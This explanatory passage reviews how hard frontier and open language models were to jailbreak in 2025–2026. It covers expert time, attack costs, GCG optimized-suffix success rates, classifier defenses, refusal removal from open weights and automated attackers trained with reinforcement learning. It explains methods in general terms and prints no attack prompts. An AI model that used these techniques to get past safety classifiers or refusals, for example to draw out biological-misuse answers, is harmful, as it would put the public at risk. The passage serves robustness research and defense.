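### How long a jailbreak takes

Testers nearly always find a working attack eventually, so they have started to measure how much effort it takes. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, records universal jailbreaks for every system the institute tested. On one leading model, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak that extracted answers about biological misuse. On another, released six months later, an expert needed more than 7 hours and had to develop a new jailbreak.

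The institute attributes the progress to added layers of protection, including classifiers, new kinds of safety training and faster fixes for known jailbreaks. But the progress is uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), by the head of the institute's red team, reports that a jailbreak took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Zou and colleagues saw a different form of narrowness in robust vision models; here, the protection is limited to a few subjects.

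More capable models are not automatically harder to break. Across the models in a public attack competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness ($R^2=0.097$). The institute concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its defenses.

The results for 2026 show the same spread. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the institute's red team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. In July, the research group FAR.AI tested four flagship models, measuring the cost of breaking them instead of the time. Its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) lists 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at about \$58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about \$278 each. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*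 (2026) estimates that breaking either would cost at least \$14,000.

FAR.AI's result for the two strongest models is compatible with the institute's finding that every system breaks, because the two tests measure different things. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview with FAR.AI's Adam Gleave, the group assembled about 1,500 attacks by combining published jailbreaks with a few of its own. It deliberately left out attackers who study each refusal and adjust the next attempt. The institute's experts do adjust, so their tests are closer to the new search that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran after each round of training. FAR.AI's test shows whether a model resists known techniques, and anyone with a few hundred dollars can break a model that fails it.

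The race between attackers and defenders that Zou and colleagues anticipated is under way, but it has been less one-sided than the one over images. The institute argues that a defense can be worth having even if attackers eventually break it, because the delay gives society time to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available.

### Optimized suffixes against the models of 2025 and 2026

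These times and prices don't measure how often optimized suffixes succeed. Most of the evidence on suffixes comes from open models, because the search needs gradients.

Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, ran GCG on three open models. The largest was GPT-OSS-20B, a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model that reasons in text before it answers. The researchers made a separate suffix for each request and repeated every search with ten random seeds. GPT-4o judged the replies to AdvBench and to a set of harmful programming requests.

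| Model | AdvBench | Harmful programming requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 62.6% | 66.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 39.9% | 63.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.0% | 12.3% |

Tan and colleagues conclude that larger models are harder to attack, probably because their loss is more complicated to minimize. Three models are not enough to establish this, because each comes from a different developer and the largest is also the only one that reasons before answering. Its training may matter more than its size.

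The search was also small. It tried 100 candidates at each of 200 steps, about a thirteenth of the total that Zou and colleagues tried per request. A longer search would probably succeed more often than 4.0% of the time. The higher rate on programming requests suggests that the model's safety training covers some subjects less well than others, as the institute found with commercial systems.

A better search raises attack success rates on some recent models. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) reports success rates of up to 34% on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, using a faster variant of GCG. The paper takes this as evidence that current safety training is insufficient. Still, this best case is well below the 84% that one universal suffix reached on Llama-2 in 2023, though the two studies used different methods and judges. In an earlier experiment, suffixes did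 not work at all on Qwen3-4B.

The ordinary safety training that Zou and colleagues asked about seems to have solved part of the problem. They also asked whether a model could become robust while keeping its abilities. The classifiers are a partial answer, since they protect a model without retraining it.

Attackers also have less reason to use suffixes than they did in 2023. Anyone with an open model's weights can remove its refusals directly, which the UK institute describes as cheap and basic, and can switch off any classifier that came with it. Attacking a commercial system requires a suffix that transfers, but suffixes rarely transfer to models with thorough preference training, and the answer still has to pass an output classifier.

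Plain-language strategies avoid several of these obstacles. A person can write one without gradients, a filter for improbable text does not stop it, and it can change with each question. But they take a skilled person's time, which the institute measures in hours.

Automation may lower that cost. The institute's red team broke one system with a custom algorithm that sent it thousands of questions and prompts. CyberScoop's September 2026 podcast *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* describes jailbreaks that researchers found on small open models and that transferred directly to frontier systems. It also covers using reinforcement learning to train AI models as attackers. Such an attacker searches over whole prompts, and its output can read like human writing.
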